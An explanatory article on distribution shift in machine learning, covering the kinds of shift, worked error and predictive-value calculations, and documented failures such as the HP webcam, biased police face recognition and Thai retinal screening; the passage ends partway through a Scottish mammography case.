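# When learned systems fail in use because conditions differ from their training

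## How training conditions and conditions of use come apart

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that finds tumours in scans, engineers collect scans labelled with the right answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The program is then used on scans of other patients, from other hospitals and machines, and the procedure does not guarantee that it will do as well on them. *Distribution shift* is a statistical difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. It is a common explanation for why systems that test well fail in practice, including medical software, driving systems and an HP webcam whose face tracking did not follow a Black user.

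Most products of this kind combine *learned components*, which are fitted to data, with parts written by hand. A driving system may use a program fitted to labelled images to recognise pedestrians, and a hand-written rule for braking. The braking rule can fail for many reasons, but not because the road differs from its training data, since it has none.

### Fitting a model and testing it

Each training example is a pair: an input x, such as a scan, and the right answer y, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, often millions of them. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the answer f(x) is when the right answer is y. Training consists of changing the adjustable numbers so as to make the average loss over the n training examples small:

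(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A small average error on the training examples does not by itself show that a model will do well on new ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the extreme case of a program that memorises every training pair, so it makes no mistakes on those pairs but can only guess at anything else. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training and count the finished model's mistakes on these held-out examples, which it has had no chance to memorise.

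Some notation makes clear what that count measures. Treat the training examples and the held-out examples alike as random draws from a probability distribution P(x, y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and right answer. The model's expected error under P is then

err(f, P) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) is a random draw from P

Nobody can observe a model's true error rate directly, but its error rate on held-out examples is a good estimate. With n held-out examples, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most √(0.25/n). That is at most one percentage point with 2,500 examples, and with 10,000, a margin of one point either way covers two standard deviations. A more cautious calculation in *Dive into Deep Learning*, which holds for finite samples and not only in the limit, gives about 15,000 examples for the same margin. These calculations apply however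 the model works inside, provided nobody has used the held-out examples to choose or tune it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that developers often reuse the same data over many rounds of development, so that information leaks from the test set into training and the reported performance becomes unrealistic.

Now let Q(x, y) be the distribution of the data in use. The expected error in use, err(f, Q), is the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) is drawn at random from Q. This is the error that affects a patient or a passenger, but the held-out test estimates err(f, P), because every held-out example came from P. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the absence of shift as P and Q being identical. In that case the two errors are equal, so the test result also estimates the error in use. If P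 and Q differ, a larger held-out set makes the estimate of err(f, P) more precise but does not help estimate err(f, Q).

*Dive into Deep Learning* gives a contrived example of how bad this can get. Suppose a model tells cats from dogs with an error of 2%, and overnight everyone swaps the two words. The error is now 98%, but inspecting the inputs would reveal no change because the pictures are the same as before. Nobody expects this to happen, but because it is possible in principle, any guarantee about err(f, Q) has to rest on an assumption about how Q relates to P. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), which derives such a guarantee, acknowledges that the error cannot be bounded without assumptions.

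### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is the frequency of each input, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given input. P(y) is the frequency of each answer, and P(x | y) is the frequency of each input among cases with that answer. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses these terms to lay out the usual classification, which sorts differences between training and use by which factor in a pair changes while the other stays fixed.

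In *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency or kind while the right answer for a given input stays the same, so P(x) P(y | x) becomes Q(x) P(y | x). An example is a program trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons of them. The correct rule still applies, since a cartoon cat is still a cat, but the program may fail because training produces a function that matches the correct rule only on inputs like the training examples. Castro and colleagues note that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation that the training data lack.

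The function may also rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it used blood from university students as the healthy samples. A model could have separated the two sets almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet without detecting the disease. Among real patients, sick and well, those differences would mostly disappear. More generally, Piratla (2023) argues in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* that some features of an input have a stable relation to the answer and others an incidental one, and that a model fitted to a finite, biased sample will use both.

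*Prevalence shift*, also known as label shift, is a change in the share of cases that have the condition sought, so that P(y) P(x | y) becomes Q(y) P(x | y). Influenza causes much the same fever and cough in July as in January, but it is far rarer in July, so a feverish patient is more likely to have something else. This shift is typical of tasks in which the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) also changes, although the disease and its definition stay the same.

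In *concept shift*, the right answer for the same input changes, so the joint distribution changes from P(x) P(y | x) to P(x) Q(y | x). For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a program that labels a picture of a cola correctly in one state may be wrong in another. In medicine, Castro and colleagues describe hospitals that use slightly different grading scales, so the same image would receive different labels.

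The three kinds differ in how much a developer can learn about the new conditions from the old data. Under covariate shift, a developer can estimate err(f, Q) from old examples by weighting each one by Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs that are more common in use than in training count for more. This works only if every input that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in training, since the weight is infinite where P(x) is zero. Under prevalence shift, the weight is Q(y)/P(y), which is easier to obtain because a disease's frequency in the new population may be known from an epidemiological study. Concept shift has no such general remedy because the old labels are wrong for the new setting, so someone has to collect new ones.

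Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. Castro and colleagues imagine a model for outlining brain tumours that is trained on scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution research scanner, then used in a clinic with weaker scanners and younger patients. Image quality, brain size and appearance, and the mix of tumour types all differ between the two settings. Works also use different terms for these shifts. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" both for a changed relation between input and answer and for the arrival of a class absent from training, such as a fox shown to a program that can only answer "cat" or "dog". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the addition of a new class as an example of label shift. The fox is better described as an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning a single input unlike those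 in the training data, which can produce a wrong answer even if the overall mix of pictures has barely changed.

### A change in the mix of people

Suppose that a model is right 98% of the time for people in group A and 70% of the time for people in group B. If the test data contain 95% A and 5% B, overall accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%

Now a buyer installs the system somewhere with equal numbers of each:

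0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 70% = 84%

The error rate has risen nearly fivefold, from 3.4% to 16%, although the model has not changed and is no worse for anyone than before. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* calls this kind of change "sub-population shift". It is also a covariate shift if the right answer for a given input does not depend on the place.

A developer could have found the weakness in the original test data, where group B supplied 5% of the examples and 1.5 of the 3.4 percentage points of error. A set of 10,000 held-out examples would have included about 500 from group B, enough to estimate its 70% accuracy to within roughly four points. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, recommend measuring performance separately on the subgroups that matter, because average accuracy can be high even when results for an under-represented group are very poor. Piratla cites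 a large gap in tests of speech recognition, where word error rates were 4% for American English and between 11% and 55% for Indian accents. Measuring subgroups separately will not expose the problem, though, if the test data contain no one from group B.

### A change in how common the condition is

The second calculation gives a system's *positive predictive value*, the share of its alarms that are correct. It depends on the system's *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, as well as on how common true cases are. If a screening system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% is used on 10,000 people, 10% of whom have the disease, it flags 800 of the 1,000 who are ill and 450 of the 9,000 who are not. Of these 1,250 alarms, 800 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 64%.

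Move the same system to a population where 1% have the disease. It now flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are not. Only 80 of 575 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 14%. In general, with prevalence π,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

A doctor could act on most of the system's alarms in the original clinic, but about six in seven are false in the new one. This change does not show up in the usual summary figures. Accuracy rises slightly, from 93.5% to just under 95%, because the system classifies healthy people more accurately than sick people, and healthy people make up a larger share of the new clinic's patients. Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It does not change, because it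 compares one case with one non-case however rare cases are.

The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, as prevalence shift does by definition, but in practice they often change. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, reports on a model whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% on a new group of older trauma patients, while its sensitivity held steady (85% before, 86% after). If prevalence were 10% in both groups, a figure chosen only for illustration, the positive predictive value would fall from 61% to 24%.

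### Results on outside data

The most direct evidence of how often a new source of data lowers performance comes from *external validation*, in which researchers test a finished model on data from a place or time that supplied none of its training data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, gathered 86 published algorithms for reading medical images. Of these, 70 did worse on outside data than on their developers' own data, 42 of them by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 21 by at least 0.10. Chance alone would make only about half of the algorithms do worse. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared inside and outside results in the 77 studies where it could and found an average fall of 6%, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

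Individual models can differ widely from the average. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model for detecting the disease whose accuracy rose slightly at an outside hospital, from 96.4% to 98.2%. In the same table, the accuracy of a model using movement and handwriting fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on a language they had left out of training. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports a drop of similar size for skin-lesion software. The best algorithm in a 2019 competition scored 82.0% on images resembling a familiar benchmark and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety of clinical practice. Both drops are in balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. The skin-lesion software had particular difficulty with diagnoses absent from its training data.

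These comparisons do not isolate the effect of distribution shift. If developers tuned a model against their own test set, its internal score was too high, and some of the drop would have occurred even on new data from the same hospital. The size of the drop is also hard to predict. Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with a larger drop and found none.

### Documented cases and the strength of the evidence

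External validation usually takes place on a researcher's computer, where a wrong answer harms no one. A documented case of failure in use has to meet four conditions:

- The system had a learned component.
- It was in real use or in a field trial. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, draw a similar line when they define production as the setting in which a product or service is available to its intended audience.
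- Someone recorded a failure.
- A source describes the conditions in which it happened.

Studies done before deployment, including all the validation results above, can show that a certain change is able to cause a certain error, but not that it did so on a given day.

The fourth condition excludes some famous examples, including the story that the US Army fitted a program to detect tanks in forests, but it detected the weather or the time of day instead. In *Dive into Deep Learning*, the pictures without tanks were taken in the early morning and those with tanks at noon, so the program relied on shadows. In Piratla's version, the tanks were photographed on a cloudy day and the empty forest on clear days, and the program relied on brightness. Neither account includes a date or the name of anyone involved. The story illustrates a shortcut well, but it is not evidence that one ever caused this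 failure.

Documented cases are also an unrepresentative sample of failures, so nobody can compute a failure rate from them. The data a system receives in use come without correct answers. As Castro and colleagues observe, this makes performance after deployment difficult or impossible to assess, and a system can keep making mistakes without anyone noticing. People tend to record failures when the harm is visible, as in a crash, or when an outsider has the data and the motive to check.

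Meeting the four conditions does not establish that shift caused the failure either. Saria and Subbaswamy list a change of environment as one of four sources of failure, along with bad or inadequate data, errors in the choice of model, and poor reporting that leads people to use a system for unintended purposes. The evidence for the causal link has three grades. The link is *shown* if someone measured it directly, for instance by running the same model under both conditions with the right answers known. It is *inferred* if an investigator or the maker concluded, without such a measurement, that the difference in conditions caused the failure. It is *conjectured* if someone merely suggested the link. An inference can be strong when the investigator had the system's logs, and deserves more suspicion when it comes from a maker who would rather blame unusual conditions than a design fault.

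Each claim about what caused a failure gets its own grade, and one failure can involve several claims. For the model tested on older trauma patients, researchers measured the loss of specificity, so the link to the new patient group as a whole is shown. The review suggests age-related changes in anatomy or poorer scans as possible reasons, but the link to either is conjectured. When several changes happen together, working out how much each one contributed to a rise in error requires separate methods.

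## Cameras and face recognition that failed on some people

The correct answer for a picture of a face doesn't depend on the lighting or the person's skin color. If a detector works on some people and fails on others, covariate shift is therefore a plausible cause, because the faces it is used on may differ from those it was trained on. The HP webcam is a famous example of such a failure, although there is little evidence that covariate shift caused it.

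### The HP webcam

On 10 December 2009, a video appeared on YouTube in which two co-workers took turns in front of an HP MediaSmart computer whose face-tracking software was supposed to follow whoever was there. The Root's *HP Webcam Racially Profiles, Freezes in Fear* named them as Desi Cryer and Wanda Zamen. According to Ferguson (2009), in *HP Investigating Alleged Racist Facial-Tracking Software*, the picture stayed still for Cryer, who is Black, moved when Zamen, who is white, came into the frame, and stopped again when he returned. Cryer, apparently joking, said that HP computers were racist. Ferguson noted that viewers could not tell how many times the two had tried this, or whether they just had a faulty machine.

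HP replied on 21 December with a blog post by Tony Welch, its lead social media strategist. He wrote that the software used "standard algorithms" that measure the difference in contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose. He suggested that the camera might have trouble detecting that contrast when too little light fell on the face from the front. HP was working with its partners to learn more, and it offered customers advice on lighting and camera settings. TIME's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* reported that HP would not discuss how it had tested the webcam or how much of the software it had designed itself. The article added that makers of camera parts often supply the software too.

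Outsiders who tried to reproduce the failure got mixed results. Consumer Reports found that the webcam needed foreground light and that people with darker skin seemed to have to sit closer, according to Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009). Staff at the news site TheGrio bought an HP Deluxe Webcam and found that it responded to people of all skin tones, according to Johnson's *HP's face-tracking webcams aren't 'racist'* (2009).

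Laptop Mag's *HP Face Tracking Software Not Racist, Just Contrast Challenged* reports the most informative retest. The reviewer and two colleagues, one white and one Black, tried an HP Envy 15 notebook. With the camera's backlight correction at its highest setting, the software tracked all three in a well-lit room, though the picture was washed out. With the correction off, the picture looked more like the one in the YouTube video, and the software lost the Black colleague but still tracked the other two. This comes close to a controlled experiment because only one setting changed. However, the test included only one Black person and used a different computer from the one in the video.

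### How a face detector of that period worked

HP's description resembles a well-known method that Viola and Jones set out in full in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004). Their detector checks one small square of a greyscale picture at a time for a face. After covering the whole picture, it repeats the scan with squares 1.25 times larger each time.

Inside a window, the detector measures contrast by adding up the brightness of the pixels in one rectangle and subtracting the total for a neighbouring rectangle. A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows about 160,000 such measurements, or features. To compute them quickly, the program builds a table whose entry at each point is the total brightness of all the pixels above it and to its left. Any rectangle's total then takes four look-ups.

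Training selects a few useful features from the 160,000. Viola and Jones started with 4,916 faces, which they labelled by hand in pictures from a random crawl of the web, and with windows from 9,500 pictures that contained no faces. For each feature f, the training procedure, called AdaBoost, finds the threshold θ that best separates faces from non-faces. The resulting test is

h(x) = 1 if p × f(x) < p × θ, and 0 otherwise

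where p is +1 or −1 and sets the direction of the comparison. AdaBoost keeps the single best test, gives more weight to the examples that it got wrong, and looks for the test that does best on the reweighted examples. After T rounds it combines the tests in a vote. A window passes if

α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x) ≥ ½ (α₁ + … + α_T)

where a test's voting weight α is larger the fewer errors it made. On faces, the first feature that AdaBoost chose compares the eye region with the upper cheeks, and the second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. Welch's blog post describes nearly the same two comparisons.

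The final detector is a cascade of 38 such votes with 6,060 features in total. The first vote uses only two features and throws out about half of the windows without faces, while keeping close to 100% of the faces. Later votes use more features on the windows that remain. A window has to pass every stage, and one rejection is final. This makes the detector fast, since the average window needs only eight feature measurements, but it also means that small losses accumulate. The share of faces that survive is the product of the shares that pass each stage:

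D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K

If a face detector has ten stages and each passes 99% of the faces that reach it, about 90% of faces pass all ten. For an unusual kind of face that each stage passes only 95% of the time, the figure is about 60%. On a standard test set of 130 pictures with 507 faces, Viola and Jones's detector found 88.4% of the faces at a setting that produced 31 false detections.

### How dim light and dark skin could combine

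Darkness alone should not make this method fail, because the detector divides the brightness values in a window by their standard deviation before measuring contrasts. If everything in the window becomes half as bright, the contrasts and the standard deviation both halve, so the result is unchanged. The correction works less well when the face is dark and the background is not.

Suppose that 20% of a window is bright background, 60% is skin and 20% is the eye region. The background has a brightness of 240 on a scale from 0 to 255. A pale face in good light has skin at 108 and eyes at 54. Now suppose that dim front lighting removes a third of the face's brightness, and that darker skin also reflects a third less light. These invented figures give the following contrasts between skin and eyes:

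| Face | Skin | Eyes | Standard deviation of window | Contrast after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paler skin, good light | 108 | 54 | 62 | 0.87 |
| Paler skin in dim light, or darker skin in good light | 72 | 36 | 72 | 0.50 |
| Darker skin in dim light | 48 | 24 | 80 | 0.30 |

A test that required a contrast of at least 0.4 would accept a face with either disadvantage alone and reject one with both. Darker faces have smaller contrasts. The detector divides these contrasts by a number that a bright background increases, and the increase is larger for darker faces.

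Viola and Jones saw this kind of failure in their own detector, which sometimes missed faces when harsh backlighting left them very dark against a light background. Ignoring extreme brightness values helped but took much more computation. Windows with almost no contrast pose a related problem, and *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm* (Wang, 2014) excludes them because they hold little information. Software of the time also reduced the detail in each frame to keep up with live video. TIME gave this as one reason the computer could not detect Cryer's face in the video when a viewer could easily see it.

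If HP's detector was of this kind, distribution shift could have entered through the thresholds, which AdaBoost sets to suit the training faces. With few dark, backlit faces in the training set, AdaBoost might choose thresholds that such faces fail, or features that work poorly on them. But a programmer could also have written the rule about eyes and cheeks by hand, and the same arithmetic would then reject the same faces without any training data. TIME described both ways of building a detector, and HP has not published its training data or proof that its detector was learned. The 2001 report *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, in which Viola and Jones presented an early version of their method, was available on HP Labs' website, but that does not show that the webcam used the method.

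The case therefore does not clearly meet the first condition for a documented failure, that the system had a learned component. Laptop Mag's test shows that, at least on the notebook it used, a change in the image could make HP's tracking fail for a dark-skinned person but not for a pale one. HP inferred the same explanation for the computer in the video, but it had an interest in blaming the lighting. The claim that the software's makers trained or tested it on too few Black faces is conjecture. YouTube commenters suggested that all the testers were white, and Laptop Mag's reviewer asked how many had dark skin, but neither had evidence.

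The failure may have been avoidable. Sensible Vision, whose face-recognition software came with some Dell computers, told TIME that its program had no trouble finding Cryer's face in the YouTube video. A competitor's claim is weak evidence, but if it is true, even the compressed video showed enough of the face for a different program to find it.

### The camera that asked about blinking

The Nikon Coolpix S630 had a different fault. Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American strategy consultant, and her brother bought one for their mother in 2009. Whenever they took a smiling portrait of each other, the camera displayed the message "Did someone blink?" even though no one had. The messages stopped when her brother opened his eyes as wide as he could.

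The Nikon camera found the face but misjudged the eyes. TIME attributed the problem to resolution and cut-offs. An eye may be only a few pixels wide in the reduced image, so a naturally narrow eye can look the same as a half-closed one. A strict cut-off triggers false warnings for people with narrow eyes, while a lenient one misses half-blinks. The best compromise depends on whose eyes the developers use to set the cut-off. If they used mostly wide eyes, the fault would be a case of covariate shift. This too is conjecture, because Nikon did not answer TIME's questions about how the blink detection worked. The company said it was working to make the warning more accurate.

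TIME also tried two Sony Cyber-shot cameras and found that they tended not to detect people with dark complexions. Sony said only that accurate tracking is not always possible.

### Error rates for different groups

None of these camera tests produced an error rate. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured error rates for a related task, using software that classifies faces as male or female. They sorted faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin types, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, two existing collections of test photographs. They therefore assembled a new collection, balanced by gender and skin type, and tested three commercial systems on it. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7%, while no system exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

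If a test set includes few people from the badly served group, its average will hide most of this gap, as in the two-group example in the previous section. Buolamwini and Gebru showed the difference in error between groups by running the same systems on all of them and comparing the results with known answers. The cause is less certain, because the make-up of public test collections suggests what data the field was using but does not establish what the three companies trained on.

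Face recognition software, which the police use, is used to check whether two pictures show the same person. It turns each face into a list of numbers, computes a similarity score for the two lists, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a reported match between pictures of different people, and a false negative is a missed match between pictures of the same person. In one-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone, the software compares a face with a single stored picture. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database.

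In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of both tasks, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs from four collections. The main finding was that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3 (reprinted in Explore AI Ethics, 2019). In good-quality photographs from applications, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans.

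NIST tested one-to-many searches on 1.6 million US mugshots from an FBI database and found more false positives for African American women. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, quoted NIST as saying that this matters because a false match in a search could lead to a false accusation. Not every algorithm had the problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

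The Security Industry Association, a trade body, objected to the emphasis on ratios. In Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, it argued that an algorithm can have different error rates for different groups and still be highly accurate for all of them. This is a fair point about one-to-one matching, where a hundredfold difference between two tiny rates may affect few people. It is weaker for searches of large databases. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match, and comparisons are independent, a search of N photographs produces at least one false match with probability

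1 − (1 − p)^N

If each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, a search of 19 million photographs has about a 2% chance of producing at least one. If the chance per comparison is a hundred times higher, at one in ten million, the chance for the whole search is about 85%. These figures are not predictions, because real comparisons are not independent and developers can set a stricter threshold for larger databases. But they show how a search can magnify a difference in error rates that would hardly matter when unlocking a phone.

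NIST has continued to test new algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, last updated in March 2025, that summarises how each algorithm's false positives and false negatives in one-to-one matching vary with age, sex and race. NIST cautions that false negatives depend strongly on image quality. A group's false negative rate can therefore be high because the photos of its members are poor, whatever the algorithm.

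### The British police database

A British test in late 2025 examined a face recognition system in daily use. Police forces across the UK use it to compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The picture may come from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a video doorbell or social media, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

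The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned an independent test of the software in the winter of 2023. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v5.5* lists the aims as helping police to understand and reduce bias and informing future investment. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, carried out the test, and its report came out on 4 December 2025.

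The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return a match when the person is not in the database. At a lower threshold setting, the rates were:

| Group | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

By these figures, which the AI Incident Database reproduces from a press report, 10,000 searches for people who were not in the database being searched would return about 4 false matches if those people were all white, 400 if they were all Asian and 550 if they were all Black. Among Black people, the rate for women is about 25 times that for men, and the rate for men is ten times that for white people of both sexes.

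The test shows that the tool made more errors for some groups at this setting. It does not isolate the reason, because the laboratory evaluated a finished product and did not compare versions trained on different data. One conjecture is that the training photographs included too few Black and Asian women. Another is that the database contributed to the errors, since a search is more likely to find a lookalike if the database holds many people of the same sex, age and ancestry.

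### Thresholds, photographs and police work

The number of wrong matches an officer sees depends on the threshold applied to the algorithm's similarity scores. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve in each group, with the same spread but a higher average for Black people than for white people. A gap of 1.75 standard deviations between the averages reproduces the rates of 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation would cut these rates to about 0.0007% and 0.5%. The ratio between the groups would grow from about 140 to nearly 700, but the number of Black people falsely matched would fall by more than 90%. With a stricter threshold, the search also misses more people who are in the database.

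Results also depended on the threshold in an earlier National Physical Laboratory test of a different product, which London's Metropolitan Police used. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported in 2023 that false positives increased when the laboratory lowered the threshold to 0.58 and 0.56, and that a statistically significant imbalance between groups began to appear at those settings.

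Police may oppose stricter settings. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. If so, continuing to use the system after its bias was known was a failure of policy, although distribution shift may help explain the software's unequal error rates.

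Photograph quality is a separate source of error. A mugshot shows a person facing a camera in controlled light, while a frame from a doorbell camera may be blurred, dark or taken from above. This difference is a covariate shift if the developer trained the software mainly on good pictures. Poor pictures would also make the task harder for a perfectly trained system, because a blurred picture fits more people. NIST's one-to-many results for African American women came from mugshots, so poor surveillance pictures cannot fully explain unequal false positives. Error rates measured on mugshots also may not hold for pictures from the street.

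People also review a wrong match before it can harm the person in the picture. Specially trained operators run the database searches, which return possible matches for the police to examine. An operator may discard a false match, or may carelessly pass it on to an investigator who treats it as an identification. The laboratory's rates describe what the software returns, not how many people the police wrongly suspected or arrested. Estimating that number by multiplying the rates by 25,000 searches a month would also require knowing how many of those searches were for people absent from the database and what threshold was in force.

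The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee local forces in Britain, said the tool had gone into operational use without adequate safeguards. It acknowledged that mitigations were now in place and that the findings applied only to this algorithm. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the problem earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

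### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm and that tests of it had found "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test. If the true false match rates were 0.04% and 0.4%, for example, 500 searches per group would produce an average of 0.2 and 2 false matches, too few to distinguish a tenfold gap from chance.

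The software was also out of date. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time of the British report, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, which adds that NIST's tests had recorded improvement. Part of the gap that the National Physical Laboratory measured may therefore come from using a five-year-old model.

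NIST found that the most accurate algorithms tend to be among the fairest, which gives some reason to expect newer software to do better. The finding does not show how much of any improvement comes from retraining on a wider range of faces. A new version may also have a different design, more training pictures of every kind, or better handling of poor images, and comparing two finished products cannot separate these effects. To measure the effect of a wider range of faces, a developer would have to train the same design twice, changing only the mix of faces, and compare each group's error rates at the same threshold.

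Even when the webcam was in use, engineers doubted that more varied training data would be enough. Vincent Hubert, a software engineer at the gesture-technology company Simbioz, told TIME that adding five images to a set of 95 might gain five correct detections but lose three others, because the new examples can change the rules in conflicting ways. Steve Russell, the founder of the security-camera company 3VR, pointed to hardware, saying that a racially inclusive training set will not help if the rest of the system cannot capture the details of the face.

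## Medical image readers in new clinics and on new machines

Programs that read medical images take a grid of pixel values as input. These values vary with the patient and with the camera, the lighting and the manufacturer's image processing. A new camera or scanner changes the pixel values but not whether the patient is ill, so it causes covariate shift.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for it each year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and a reply can take ten weeks. A Google Health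 program detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle answer within ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied this program in 11 Thai clinics over eight months, watching nurses screen patients and interviewing them. The program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject pictures below a certain quality, but the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, wrote that lighting varied between clinics and that blurs or dark areas could hide parts of the eye that the program had to analyze.

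Patients whose images the program rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing a picture, and were frustrated when they believed that a rejected scan showed no disease. Slow internet connections, a problem unrelated to distribution shift, caused further delays because the program ran on remote computers. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours, though people had been waiting since 6 a.m. When the program worked, nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

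### Refusing an image and misreading it

If the program misreads a damaged retina as healthy, the patient goes home and nobody may notice the mistake. A rejected image, by contrast, is obvious at once. The designers intended the program to reject images too poor to judge, but rejection becomes a failure when it happens so often that the clinic cannot do its work.

A laboratory test can miss the problem of ungradable images if it includes only gradable ones. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), for example, compared a program with human graders on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme. Suppose a program accepts 80 of every 100 images and reads 90% of those correctly. Its accuracy on accepted images is 90%, but the clinic gets a correct answer for only 72 of every 100 images. A more lenient quality cut-off would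 let more images through but probably cause more misreadings, since the extra images would be the hardest to read.

The link between poor light and the rejections is inferred, because Google's researchers saw the conditions in the clinics but did not report photographing the same eyes in good and bad light. The program may also have been stricter than necessary, since Beede noted that clinicians differ on which images they can grade. Her team changed the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records, and the patient was no longer automatically sent to an ophthalmologist.

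*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured how well the program detected disease in routine Thai screening. The analysis covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, and regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the program's sensitivity was 91.4% and the specialists' was 84.8%. Both had a specificity of about 95%.

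These results do not show that Google had fixed the rejections, even though they came out two years after the clinic observations. Screening ran from December 2018 to March 2020, before Beede and colleagues published. Of the patients analysed, 31.5% were referred, whether for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The two studies are compatible because a program can detect disease very well and still reject many of the pictures a busy clinic produces.

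### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the service calls the woman back for more tests if the reading is suspicious. Researchers in Aberdeen tested how a commercial program called Mia would have performed as a reader in the surrounding region by running it on stored images from 2016 to 2019. Mia gives each set of images a score from 0 to 1 and recommends calling the woman back if the score reaches a threshold.

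Mia's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, supplied a threshold of 0.1117. At that setting, Mia would have called back 47.7% of the 55,916 women, compared with 5.0% in practice. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions, the Hologic model that the Scottish service used. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. The main fault was the threshold, which was far too low for these images.

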